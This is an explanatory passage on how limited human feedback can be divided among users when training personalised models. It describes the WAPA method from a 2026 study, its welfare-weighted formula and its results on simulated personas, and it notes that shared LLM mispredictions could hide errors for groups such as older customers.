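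An accurate overall figure can also hide poor results for a particular group. If a tenth of the shop's customers are over 75, a random audit of 500 will include about 50 of them, and the margin of error for this group could be as much as 14 percentage points. To measure more precisely how well the judge's labels match these customers' wishes, the shop would have to deliberately include more of them in the audit and then reduce their weight in the overall average. Somebody has to decide which groups deserve the extra precision, a choice similar to deciding who votes on a constitution's principles.

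### Dividing human feedback among people

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes such a decision in its method for allocating a limited number of human answers. The method is meant to train a model that adapts to each user's profile. A small LLM first predicts which of two responses each person would prefer, and these predictions serve as training labels. People then answer some of the comparisons themselves, and their answers replace the predictions.

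The method, called WAPA (welfare-aware preference acquisition), gives each person a score U for how accurately the labels represent them. U is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels, so it is 1 when every label is right. WAPA chooses the comparison with the greatest benefit, which is approximately proportional to:

expected error of the label × the person's weight × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

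The weight lets a developer favour a chosen group, and ρ sets how much priority goes to people the labels represent badly. At ρ = 1 the last term is always 1, so these people get no special priority. At ρ = −5, correcting the same error is worth about 1.6 times as much for a person with a score of 0.75 as for one with 0.85. After each choice, WAPA raises that person's estimated score, which lowers the priority of asking them more questions.

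The errors aren't known in advance, so WAPA estimates them with three larger LLMs. If the small model gives a response a 90% chance of winning and the larger ones average 30%, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If all the models give 90%, it is 0.09.

Most of the "people" in the experiments were simulated. The main tests used collections of 67 to 77 invented personas from Africa, Asia, North America and Europe, and a language model had produced their preferences. The favoured group was a random 10% of the personas in each collection, not a real minority. "Asking" a persona meant revealing its label in the dataset. These are the scores for the African personas, out of 100, when WAPA or a random draw could reveal 20% of the labels:

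| How the labels were chosen | All personas | Worst-represented 10% | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None revealed | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal weights and ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight for the group and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Favouring the group improved its labels by 4 points, with little loss for everyone else. Doubling the group's weight had a much stronger effect when badly represented personas got no extra priority. The favoured tenth then received more than a third of all questions, and the average for the worst-represented personas fell.

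Ding and colleagues then trained models with DPO on the mixed labels. When WAPA chose which 20% of the labels to reveal, the models closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on predictions alone and training on the dataset's true labels. They closed 40% to 49% of the gap when the revealed labels were for the comparisons the small model was most uncertain about.

However, the choice of whom to favour hardly affected the trained models. Across four settings of the weight and ρ, the scores for the average persona, the worst-represented personas and the favoured group each changed by at most 0.13 points in the two collections the researchers checked. Choosing labels with WAPA instead of at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points. So the 4-point improvement in the group's labels is good evidence of how the budget was divided, but weak evidence that the group would get a better model.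 Part of that improvement is automatic, because every revealed label counts as having no error.

The study also involved real people in two smaller ways. The researchers tested the selection method on 3,130 Americans' recorded answers to 30 survey questions each, and report that it improved the labels there too, but they trained no models on this data. Thirteen people also ranked the trained models' responses to 96 prompts by how well each response suited the persona. On average, they ranked WAPA's model about as highly as the one trained on all the true labels, although they put the latter first more often. The persona was invented, and nobody in the study received responses from a model trained on their own preferences.

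WAPA's reliance on LLMs to find errors could be a weakness with real groups. If the small model and the three larger ones all mispredict what customers over 75 want in the same way, the expected errors will be low, and WAPA will send those customers few questions. A random audit within the group would reveal the mistake.
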